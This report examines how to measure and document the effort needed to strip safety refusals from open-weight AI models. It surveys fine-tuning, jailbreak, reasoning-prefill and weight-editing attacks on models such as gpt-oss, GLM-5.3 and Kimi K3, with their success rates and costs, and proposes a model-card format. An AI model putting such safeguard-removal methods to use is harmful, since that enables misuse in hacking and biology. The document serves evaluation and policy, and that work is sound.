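The main baseline was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

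| Biology test | Experts' score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the other open models |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts, above the other open models |
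| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Below the experts, level with Kimi K2 |

The experts' scores, which are not averages, include the 36.4% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile and the 80% scored by a group of experts when their most popular answer counted. The median expert scored 42% on the protocol-error test, and OpenAI says no model reached that score.

The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test except the one for practical know-how, where it was one point ahead. In OpenAI's model card, however, o3 scored highest on that test as well. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so a one-point lead means very little. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On those tests, the altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

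OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, and gave them no browser in its own tests. It used only prompts to get past their refusals. The measured lead of gpt-oss over them is therefore probably too large, which supports the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. The study also does not show how capable those rivals would be after the same treatment.

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably have obtained much of it.

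The cybersecurity tests used hacking contests and five simulated computer networks. In the contests, the model has to recover a hidden string by exploiting a flawed program. Malicious fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level contests by less than the margin of error. The resulting score was three percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI's card. No model broke into any of the simulated networks unaided.

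Removing refusals did not improve results here, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Access to a browser did not help either, and the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from weaknesses that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many tries, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

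Open-weight models still seem to rarely refuse requests to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, though most closed models now refuse them. *CyberDualEval* (2026) included 860 such requests. Five of seven closed models refused all of them, while three open-weight models refused ten, five and zero. The model that refused none was GLM 5.3. Vonk reported that Anthropic had spent about $4,400 removing GLM 5.3's refusals, but an attacker would not need to spend that money for tasks like these.

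OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (which evaluates advanced models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. Some of these changes made the measurements more accurate. For instance, OpenAI corrected a version of the protocol-error test that had overestimated performance, and separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability.

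According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered only recommendations from the review it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. It says its conclusions did not change when OpenAI reviewed its report, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

METR's main remaining concern was what "High" meant. o3 had earlier beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, falling short only on the protocol-error test. A verdict of "below High" for a model close to o3 therefore depended heavily on that test, which has 108 questions. At a score of 40%, the choice of questions alone gives a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. OpenAI then added the test with unpublished protocols, on which o3 also scored below the experts, so the verdict no longer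 depended on a single test.

When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can compare the scores with those of experts and other models, but they can't check OpenAI's verdict without the thresholds.

METR also pointed out that OpenAI had not asked the reviewers to consider anyone with greater resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. Other people could then use those weights to cause harm.

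### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token, while Inkling-Small has 276 billion in total. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes three kinds of test: the company's own evaluations across a range of harms, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues developed the safety-gap measure, was the outside tester for weapons and cybersecurity. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

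Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The card gives no scores for these variants, reporting only that the company found no material uplift beyond what was already available. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) does the same. The safety scores in both cards are for the models as released.

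| Released model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |

FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses requests related to weapons and violence while still answering harmless ones that look similar. A high score is good in every column, including the one for StrongREJECT, whereas in the tampering studies a high StrongREJECT score means a more harmful model. Inkling's 98.6% and TamperBench's 0.90 therefore have opposite meanings, which a reader comparing them could easily miss.

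The cards don't show how much better the altered Inkling did than the released one, how much computing altering it took, or whether the company altered any rival models for comparison. Those details matter most for judging the conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab also said at the launch that it was still studying how fine-tuning on its own service affects safety behaviour, so business customers can't yet learn from the cards how well the refusals hold up in ordinary use.

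### How hard the testers tried

Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is, because the model may be able to do more than the testers got it to do. The same problem affects published estimates of how hard refusals are to remove. A developer that hopes to release a model has little commercial reason to seek a high score, so readers need to know how much effort went into the test.

The gpt-oss study suggests, fairly convincingly, that Wallace and colleagues were close to the limit of what their methods could reach. Besides the main training runs, they tried having the model imitate successful solutions to hacking challenges and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Taking a majority vote among many answers didn't improve the biology scores either.

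They also list the limitations of their work. Their training data was small and patchy, and it included no examples of newly discovered real-world software flaws. Their tools were simple, and other researchers had already done better in hacking tests by dividing the work among several agents. They did no further pretraining on biology texts, which might have added knowledge that OpenAI's data filter had kept out.

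### How the result ages

Anyone who has the gpt-oss weights can apply later improvements in training and software to them. The cybersecurity result may well become outdated sooner than the biology result, because better supporting software could make up for some of the model's trouble with time limits and tools. Missing knowledge is harder to make up for, though a good search tool would help.

The reference points used to judge a model also go out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. By April 2026, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across all major operating systems and browsers. "Slightly worse than o3" described gpt-oss well to readers in 2025, but it won't mean much to someone who has never used o3. Experts'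 scores on a fixed set of questions are a better reference because they stay the same.

Comparisons with other open-weight models can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, and OpenAI reports that they were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. If the deadline had been earlier, gpt-oss might have looked like a modest advance in hazardous biology, even though its abilities would have been the same.

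A model's ranking depends on which other models it is compared with, even when no new ones have been released. At its launch, Inkling had the highest FORTRESS score for harmful requests of the six open-weight models in the company's table, just ahead of a model that scored 77.6%. The card for Inkling-Small, dated 15 days later, uses a different set of models for comparison, including MiniMax M2.7, which scored 86.3%.

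A rule that allows any release scoring close to the best existing open-weight model can also let the overall risk rise gradually. If each new model scores two points above the previous best, every developer can truthfully call the added risk small, but after ten releases the best score is 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the difference from existing models. Thinking Machines Lab likewise says that finding no advance over existing models is important but not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility or ease of customisation made harmful abilities easier to use.

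### Casual misusers

One reply is that most people who might misuse a model, unlike the attacker OpenAI imagines, have little money or skill and perhaps only a passing interest, so a small obstacle could stop them. In the formula, *n*(*C*) may be flat between $12 and $120 but fall steeply between no work and a weekend of reading about fine-tuning. If so, refusals prevent a good deal of harm even when an expert can remove them in minutes.

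This is plausible, but it is a better argument for having refusals than for measuring the cost of removing them. A casual misuser would probably give up on both the $12 model and the $120 model. The difference matters only to people who are willing to do some work but can't do ten times as much.

The reply is weaker still because a casual misuser can often download a copy that someone else has already altered. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. One expert can supply altered models to many novices, which is why OpenAI could define its threshold in terms of novices and still test with an expert attacker.

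The difficulty of removing refusals still matters somewhat when people can't easily get or run a copy that someone else has altered. An obscure model may never be altered, and the first altered copy of a popular one always takes some time to appear. Very large models are also hard to run. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a casual user would have to find a company willing to host an altered copy. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes, which fits on a single top-end processor, and it scores about as well as Inkling on several coding tests. The hardware needed for models of this size may deter more people than the refusals do.

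All of this evidence is indirect. It shows that altered models are available and that some people use them, but not how many others tried to get past a model's refusals and gave up. Without that number, nobody can say how much harm a tenfold increase in the cost of removing refusals would prevent.

### Which number for which question

Which figure is useful depends on what the reader has to decide. A bank choosing a model for its customer service has little use for a biology score, while an official worried about biological weapons learns almost nothing from knowing that a model's refusals can be removed for $12.

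| Figure | Question it helps with | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to threshold | How much work does the first person to remove the refusals have to do? | A better attack, or a shared copy of the altered model |
| Harm score at a fixed budget | How readily and how well does the model answer harmful requests after a stated attack? | A better attack |
| Ability without refusals, compared with experts | What could someone do with the model if the refusals were no obstacle? | Better training methods and tools |
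| Ability without refusals, compared with other open-weight models | Does this release give people something they could not already download? | The next release of a comparable model |

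## What model documentation and outside assessments report

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab altered their models before release to test what the models could do without refusals. Most developers of popular open-weight models have not reported such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely used language models and found a tampering test for only one, gpt-oss. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

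### A survey from October 2025

Casper and colleagues picked the ten organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025 and had the most downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of 15 October that year. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model, and the documentation of six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. For each model, they noted which of five kinds of safeguard the developer mentioned.

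| Safeguard | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and their origins | 0 | 0 |

The zero count for tamper-resistant training is easy to understand because, in re-tests, TAR removed nearly all of a model's ability to do school mathematics and its defence didn't last. The low count for testing is harder to excuse, since a developer can test a copy of the model without making the released version worse, and a basic fine-tuning attack costs very little.

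The survey measured how much developers wrote, from a sentence to a whole paper, not the quality of the work. Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers don't use these techniques, they use them without documenting them, or the techniques aren't good enough yet. Someone choosing a model can't tell which explanation applies, and an unpublished test doesn't help them, even if its result was excellent.

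Some of the companies also publish separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, to run alongside the main model. The survey left these out because users can easily switch them off.

Choosing models by downloads also has a drawback. The list includes Llada-8B, a small research model, but nothing from Meta or Mistral, two well-known developers of open-weight models. Choosing the models with the most dangerous abilities would have produced a different list, and the share with a tampering test might have been higher or lower.

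### Documentation since the survey

The finding that gpt-oss was the only model whose developer had reported testing altered versions was out of date by July 2026, when Thinking Machines Lab reported doing so for Inkling. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting results on any safeguards benchmark.

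| Model | Date of the evidence | Tampering test by the developer | Measure | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Yes | Ability in biology and cybersecurity after malicious fine-tuning | Scores beside those of experts and rival models |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, GLM-4.5 and five others | October 2025 | No mention | None | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No results for safeguards of any kind | None | None |
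| Inkling and Inkling-Small | July 2026 | Yes | Ability with refusals suppressed | None |

Only one row has a published number, and it measures what an altered model can do, not the effort needed to alter it. The survey predates GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its count of one in ten doesn't establish what these companies do now. It also provides no evidence about Meta or Mistral.

Model cards have room for tampering results. Z.ai's card for its next model, *GLM-5.3*, describes the company's hacking tests, including their settings. On one set of 869 tasks, Z.ai ran the model once per task under time limits of two and six hours, and adjusted for how fast each rival model produces text. On another test, it allowed up to 300 rounds of interaction. A tampering result would need about this much detail.

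Documentation can also become less detailed when other companies distribute a model. NVIDIA publishes its own card for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The card gives benchmark scores for reasoning and knowledge but lists the testing data and testing properties as "Undisclosed". Businesses that find a model through a distributor depend on the information the distributor passes on, so a tamper-resistance figure would be of little use to them unless the distributor included it.

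### What CAISI tested

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model's release. For the part on safeguards, the testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They put each request to the model plainly and then with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. For each model, they used whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way.

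The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, so an attacker who relies on prompts may have to accept worse help. Dombrowski and colleagues' direct edits suggest that someone who alters the weights may not face the same trade-off. A model can therefore do well against jailbreaks and still lose its refusals easily when its weights are tampered with.

CAISI acknowledges that it tested no version of any model with the trained refusals removed, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. On its summary page, CAISI (2026) adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust those safeguards are against prompts. Readers therefore learn that tampering is possible, but they cannot tell from the assessment whether GLM-5.2 resists it better than another model.

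CAISI probably could have measured how easily the model's refusals can be removed. It had downloaded the weights and was running the model on rented data-centre processors. A short fine-tuning attack would have added little to the cost of a study that already covered mathematics, software, biology and hacking.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US models. CAISI tested the US models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only its training. The results fairly reflect what users of each model would encounter, but they don't show that Z.ai trained its model to refuse less well, because the filters may account for part of the gap. The biology test also scored willingness and detail without checking accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as harmful.

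Testing the same model with and without a filter could separate the effect of training on refusals from the effect of the filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3, which has a filter, with the official weights on another company's servers, without one. But only the hosted version used step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of any difference in refusals came from the filter.

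### Tasks with no refusal to remove

Refusal rates depend heavily on how testers word the task. In the same CAISI study, testers gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with no openly malicious purpose stated. The model never refused, in up to 300 turns per task. With only ten tasks, a true refusal rate as high as 26% would still produce no refusals one time in twenty, if the tasks were independent. Even so, the difference from the results on the 30 malicious requests is large.

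The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI's 30 requests show that GLM-5.2 does sometimes refuse, although "refused none" suggests otherwise when read alone. The model had learned to decline requests that state a bad purpose. Either it had not learned to decline the same kind of work when no such purpose was stated, or Z.ai had chosen not to teach it to.

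The unaltered model already reaches the harm threshold on SaferAI's tasks, so its cost to threshold, as defined earlier, is zero. On CAISI's malicious requests, there are refusals to remove, so the cost is above zero. If Z.ai published a single figure, such as $500, it would be accurate for CAISI's requests but badly misleading for SaferAI's tasks. Readers would take it as the price of getting help with hacking, when in many cases a plainly worded request is enough.

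The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found the same weakness in Kimi K3 when they tested it together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step break-in on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The same break-in would take a human expert about 20 hours.

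Developers can defend this behaviour because security professionals write attack code to prove that a flaw is real, and a model that refused would be less useful to them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said GLM-5.3's protections should distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised testing. The choice may be reasonable, but it makes any single refusal figure for such a model hard to interpret.

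### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. This is a form of staged release, which none of the developers in the October 2025 survey had documented.

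The company described screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks, but a downloaded copy of the model comes with only the last of these protections.

Anthropic tested how effective that training was. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and concludes that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

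In a blog summary of the analysis, Vonk breaks the range down by method, with 50 attempts at each variant. A misleading prompt worked 64% of the time, writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time, and altering the weights worked every time. The margin of error on the 64% is about 13 percentage points, so the difference between the first two methods is unlikely to be due to chance.

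The contrast with Claude is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic could try only one of the three methods on Claude, the misleading prompt, because customers can't write Claude's reasoning for it or change its weights. This shows the value of keeping a model on the developer's servers, but it doesn't show how long Claude's trained refusals would last if its weights became public. TamperBench's results for undefended models give little reason to expect Claude's refusals to hold up much better.

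Anthropic also has a commercial interest in finding that open weights are unsafe, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and some of them have outside support. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and also rated the model's hacking ability above that of any earlier open-weight model. The claim about safeguards has less support from disinterested testers, though anyone with the weights and enough hardware can check it.

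### The dollar figure

Anthropic reported that altering GLM-5.3's weights cost about $4,400, a figure that comes with more of the necessary context than most of its kind. According to Vonk, the work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, which implies a price of about $2 per GPU-hour. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. Its score on science questions did not fall.

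That gives a cost, a unit, a score before and after, and a check on general ability. It resembles the cost to threshold defined earlier, but the threshold is a refusal rate, which doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone. One science test is also a narrow check on ability. The figure comes second-hand from a blog, so it needs checking against Anthropic's own text before it goes into a table of costs.

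The sum covers only computing. Few people will have to pay it, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release, according to Vonk. Running one still requires data-centre hardware.

Z.ai could have produced the same figure itself during the two weeks it held back the weights, since 2,200 GPU-hours take about a day and a half on 64 processors. The result might have changed its decision. Anthropic's test came a month after the release, when nobody could recall the model. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but they measured hacking ability and did not report a test of altered weights.

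### One benchmark, four scores

Outside assessors mostly report what a model can do, and they don't always score it the same way. Several used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control.

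| Model | Tester (2026) | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July | 21.4% | Share of all stages reached |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | Success rate on the same benchmark |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September | 61.1% | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, September | 12% | Complete attacks, 50 of 410 attempts |

The two scores for GLM-5.3, both from Vonk's summary, differ by a factor of five. CAISI kept the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted every attempt and accepted only complete attacks. Both methods are valid, because an attacker with plenty of time cares about the best attempt, while a defender estimating how often attacks will succeed cares about the average. But a reader who compared Anthropic's 12% for GLM-5.3 with CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 would wrongly conclude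 that the newer model was worse at hacking.

The two testers agree more closely when each compares models by its own method. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 about level with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced five months earlier. Mythos Preview completed 56 of 410 attacks, and the difference between the two models was well within chance. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models. Both results describe nearly the same gap, though Anthropic's sounds more alarming.

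UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A lag in months is easier to compare across benchmarks than a raw score, but it doesn't show how harmful the open or closed models are.

In October, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for any openly available model. Because one success per scenario was enough, this is again a best-case count, and it can't be converted into an ExploitBench score.

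Rankings from these assessments were also soon out of date. In its 17 July summary, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 did better at hacking, scoring 32% on ExploitBench. By mid-September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 above every earlier open model.

Size may limit who can test resistance to tampering in the newest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card lists 2.8 trillion weights, about 350 times as many as the largest models in TamperBench's main comparison. At four bits per weight, they take up about 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of eighteen 80-gigabyte processors before any fine-tuning begins. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so by the earlier approximation a run of 1,000 steps would take only about 7 GPU-hours and cost $18. But many university groups would struggle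 to get enough processors at once, and a search of 40 runs per attack would be harder still. The developer and a few well-funded institutes may be the only groups likely to measure tamper resistance in models of this size.

### What official texts require

No official text discussed here prescribes a figure for tamper resistance. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest, as it calls for signatories to have safety measures that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Signatories must describe these measures and their limitations in a report to the EU's AI Office, but they need not publish the full report, and the Code sets no unit or threshold for tampering.

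California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but lets them choose the tests. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI estimates Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is below that threshold.

NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk and the White House's newer framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models are both voluntary. The Next Web reports that the White House framework does not yet cover open models. A developer can therefore meet these expectations by describing its safeguards, without measuring how much effort it would take to remove them.

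## What a comparable model card entry would contain

Makers of safes, smartcards and encryption software publish ratings of how much effort it takes to defeat their products. A developer publishing a tamper-resistance figure for a model could borrow much from these ratings, but all three depend on conditions that no longer hold once the model's weights are public.

### Minutes for safes

American safes carry classes such as TL-30 or TXTL-60X6, and ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) lists ten of them. The letters show whether the test used tools, torches or explosives, the first number is the time in minutes, and "X6" means testers attacked the body as well as the door. A buyer can see from a TL-30 label that nobody tested the safe against a torch or through the back wall.

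For a TL-30 rating, two testers get 30 minutes of net working time, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The clock runs only while they are using their tools. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, according to *Burglary Rating Classification* by the retailer Security Safe Store. The rating sets the time limit, the threshold for success and the permitted attacks in advance.

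The European standard combines time and tools in one score. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces it, gives the formula

resistance value = *c* × (total minutes of tool use) + (sum of the tools' basic values).

A tool's basic value reflects how hard it is to obtain, carry and operate. The coefficient *c* reflects noise, smoke and anything else that could get a burglar caught, and testers use the highest coefficient among their tools. Suppose a quiet drill has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 10, while a loud cutter has 10 and 20. Fourteen minutes with the drill and six minutes with the cutter both come to 80 units, the minimum for full entry to a grade II safe. (The tool values are invented, but the 80 is real.)

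The testers first study the safe's drawings and must choose the tools and plan most likely to produce the lowest value. They also switch off optional features that could raise the value, such as time locks, and leave in those that could lower it. The standard acknowledges that results depend on the team's skill and recommends accredited laboratories that take part in joint tests.

### Points for chips

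Under Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of computer products, testers score an attack by what the attacker needs. The smartcard version is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Testers score the attack once for finding it and once for repeating it from written instructions, then add the two totals.

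The table applies ENISA's points to an imagined attack on the refusals of a small open-weight model. An expert spends several days finding the attack, and a less skilled person then repeats it in under an hour on one rented processor.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 |
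| Equipment | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

A chip needs at least 16 points on its easiest attack for the lowest rating, "Basic", and 31 for "High". The imagined attack scores 12, so the model would get no rating. Knowledge and access add no points, because this developer has described its methods and anyone can download the weights. If the testers counted the processor as specialised equipment, the total would rise to 16 and the model would just qualify for "Basic".

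ENISA scores finding an attack separately from repeating it because an attack becomes much easier once someone posts a script online. This matches the earlier distinction between the resources needed for a whole search and for its best run. Under another ENISA rule, the second column scores zero if the first attacker extracts a master key common to every card, since nobody has to repeat the work. Posting a copy of a model with its refusals removed has the same effect, so the model in the table would be left with 8 points.

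Copying the whole scheme would be a mistake. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, complains that people use the smartcard method outside its intended scope because few alternatives exist. The method focuses on physical attacks, while connected devices mostly face remote ones. A points total also does not show its components, which a model card has room to list.

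### Dates for encryption keys

The US standards institute NIST rates encryption by "security strength", measured in bits. Breaking *k*-bit protection takes about 2 to the power *k* operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a NIST draft, gives 112 bits as the minimum for US federal agencies and discusses a move to 128, which would take 65,536 times as much work to break.

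NIST also gives each method a status. An "acceptable" method is approved, a "deprecated" one carries some risk that the data's owner must weigh, and a "disallowed" one is no longer permitted for the stated purpose. "Legacy use" allows a method only for data that was protected earlier. A method's status can change even if its strength doesn't. NIST had planned to disallow public-key methods with 112 bits of strength on 1 January 2031. Under its later plan, reproduced by the energy-industry standards body NAESB, NIST would deprecate 112-bit digital signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

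Copies of such dates can easily become outdated. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025), a software company's page, reproduces NIST's table with a warning that it was accurate as of early 2025. That December, Barker and Barker (2025) proposed deleting the time frames from the guide the table came from and referring readers to a single separate document. People copy model cards too, so a card should contain the measurement and its date, and any verdict such as "adequate" should go on a page that someone keeps up to date.

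The history of the DES cipher shows how a rating in dollars becomes outdated. The US government adopted DES in 1977 with a 56-bit key. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a slower machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. It tried keys one after another, as Diffie and Hellman had proposed, so a full search still meant trying 2 to the power 56 keys, but the price of the machine had fallen by a factor of about 80 in 21 years. A refusal figure can also become outdated as machines get cheaper, but better attacks can reduce the number of operations as well.

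### Where the comparison fails

A safe only has to resist a burglar until someone arrives. That is why the European standard gives noisy tools a higher coefficient and requires safes of grade III and above to have a hole for an alarm cable or a way to connect one later. Nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model, so an extra 15 hours of work makes removing refusals more expensive but doesn't give anyone time to intervene.

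An attack on a smartcard also has to succeed before the card is deactivated or replaced. In one of ENISA's examples, the issuer deactivates a lost card within days, so an attack that takes a week is useless. ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit for cards with system-wide keys, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that time. Released model weights have no such limit, because they don't expire and their developer can't recall them.

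A tamper-resistance figure is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model or keep it private. After release, the developer can't protect copies of the weights that others already have, just as replacing an encryption key doesn't protect data that someone has already copied in weakly encrypted form. Barker and Roginsky accept that restricting decryption does nothing about the risk to copied data, and recommend telling users about it. Once a model is released, the figure can only help people who have yet to decide whether to host, adapt or rely on it.

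### A specimen entry

Everything in this entry is invented, including the model, the attack suite and all the results.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron-8B-Instruct 1.2, 8 billion weights, identified by a checksum |
| Safeguard tested | Trained refusals only, with no outside filters and no claim about missing knowledge |
| Attack suite | Suite 2.1, with seven fine-tuning attacks and two that need no training. The developer did not train against any of them |
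| Budget | Up to 1,000 steps a run, each with eight sequences of up to 2,048 tokens |
| Trials | 40 for each attack, then five repeats of each attack's best settings with new random seeds |
| Harm measure and threshold | StrongREJECT with a named grader, threshold 0.50, final scores on fresh prompts |
| Utility limit | A loss of one tenth on MMLU-Pro, from 0.44 to no lower than 0.396 |
| Result: least effort to threshold | 120 steps (median of five repeats, range 80 to 210), or about 16 cents of computing |
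| Result: harm at full budget | 0.85 ± 0.03, with 11% of requests refused |
| Result: attacks without training | Highest score 0.34, below the threshold |
| Reference model | The same model before its tamper-resistance training: 40 steps (range 30 to 60), harm 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Tester | Two of the developer's staff for four weeks. An outside laboratory repeated the best attack |
| Date | 3 November 2026 |
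| Re-test | On new weights, a new suite version or a cheaper published attack, and after 12 months at the latest |

### What each field prevents

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Including one helps keep readers from applying a result to different weights with the same name, which could easily happen with the two published versions of TAR's biology model. Stating the safeguard keeps readers from taking a refusal score as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

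The suite's version matters because a stronger set of attacks can reverse a result, as it did for one defence in TamperBench. The version also has to specify exactly which training data is used. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning data made a large difference to an attack's success.

The entry would state the attack budget, because otherwise a developer could report a mild attack and let readers assume it was severe. The number of trials shows how hard the testers searched, and the repeats show whether the best result was luck. The suite includes two attacks that involve no training, because a count of fine-tuning steps can't measure them.

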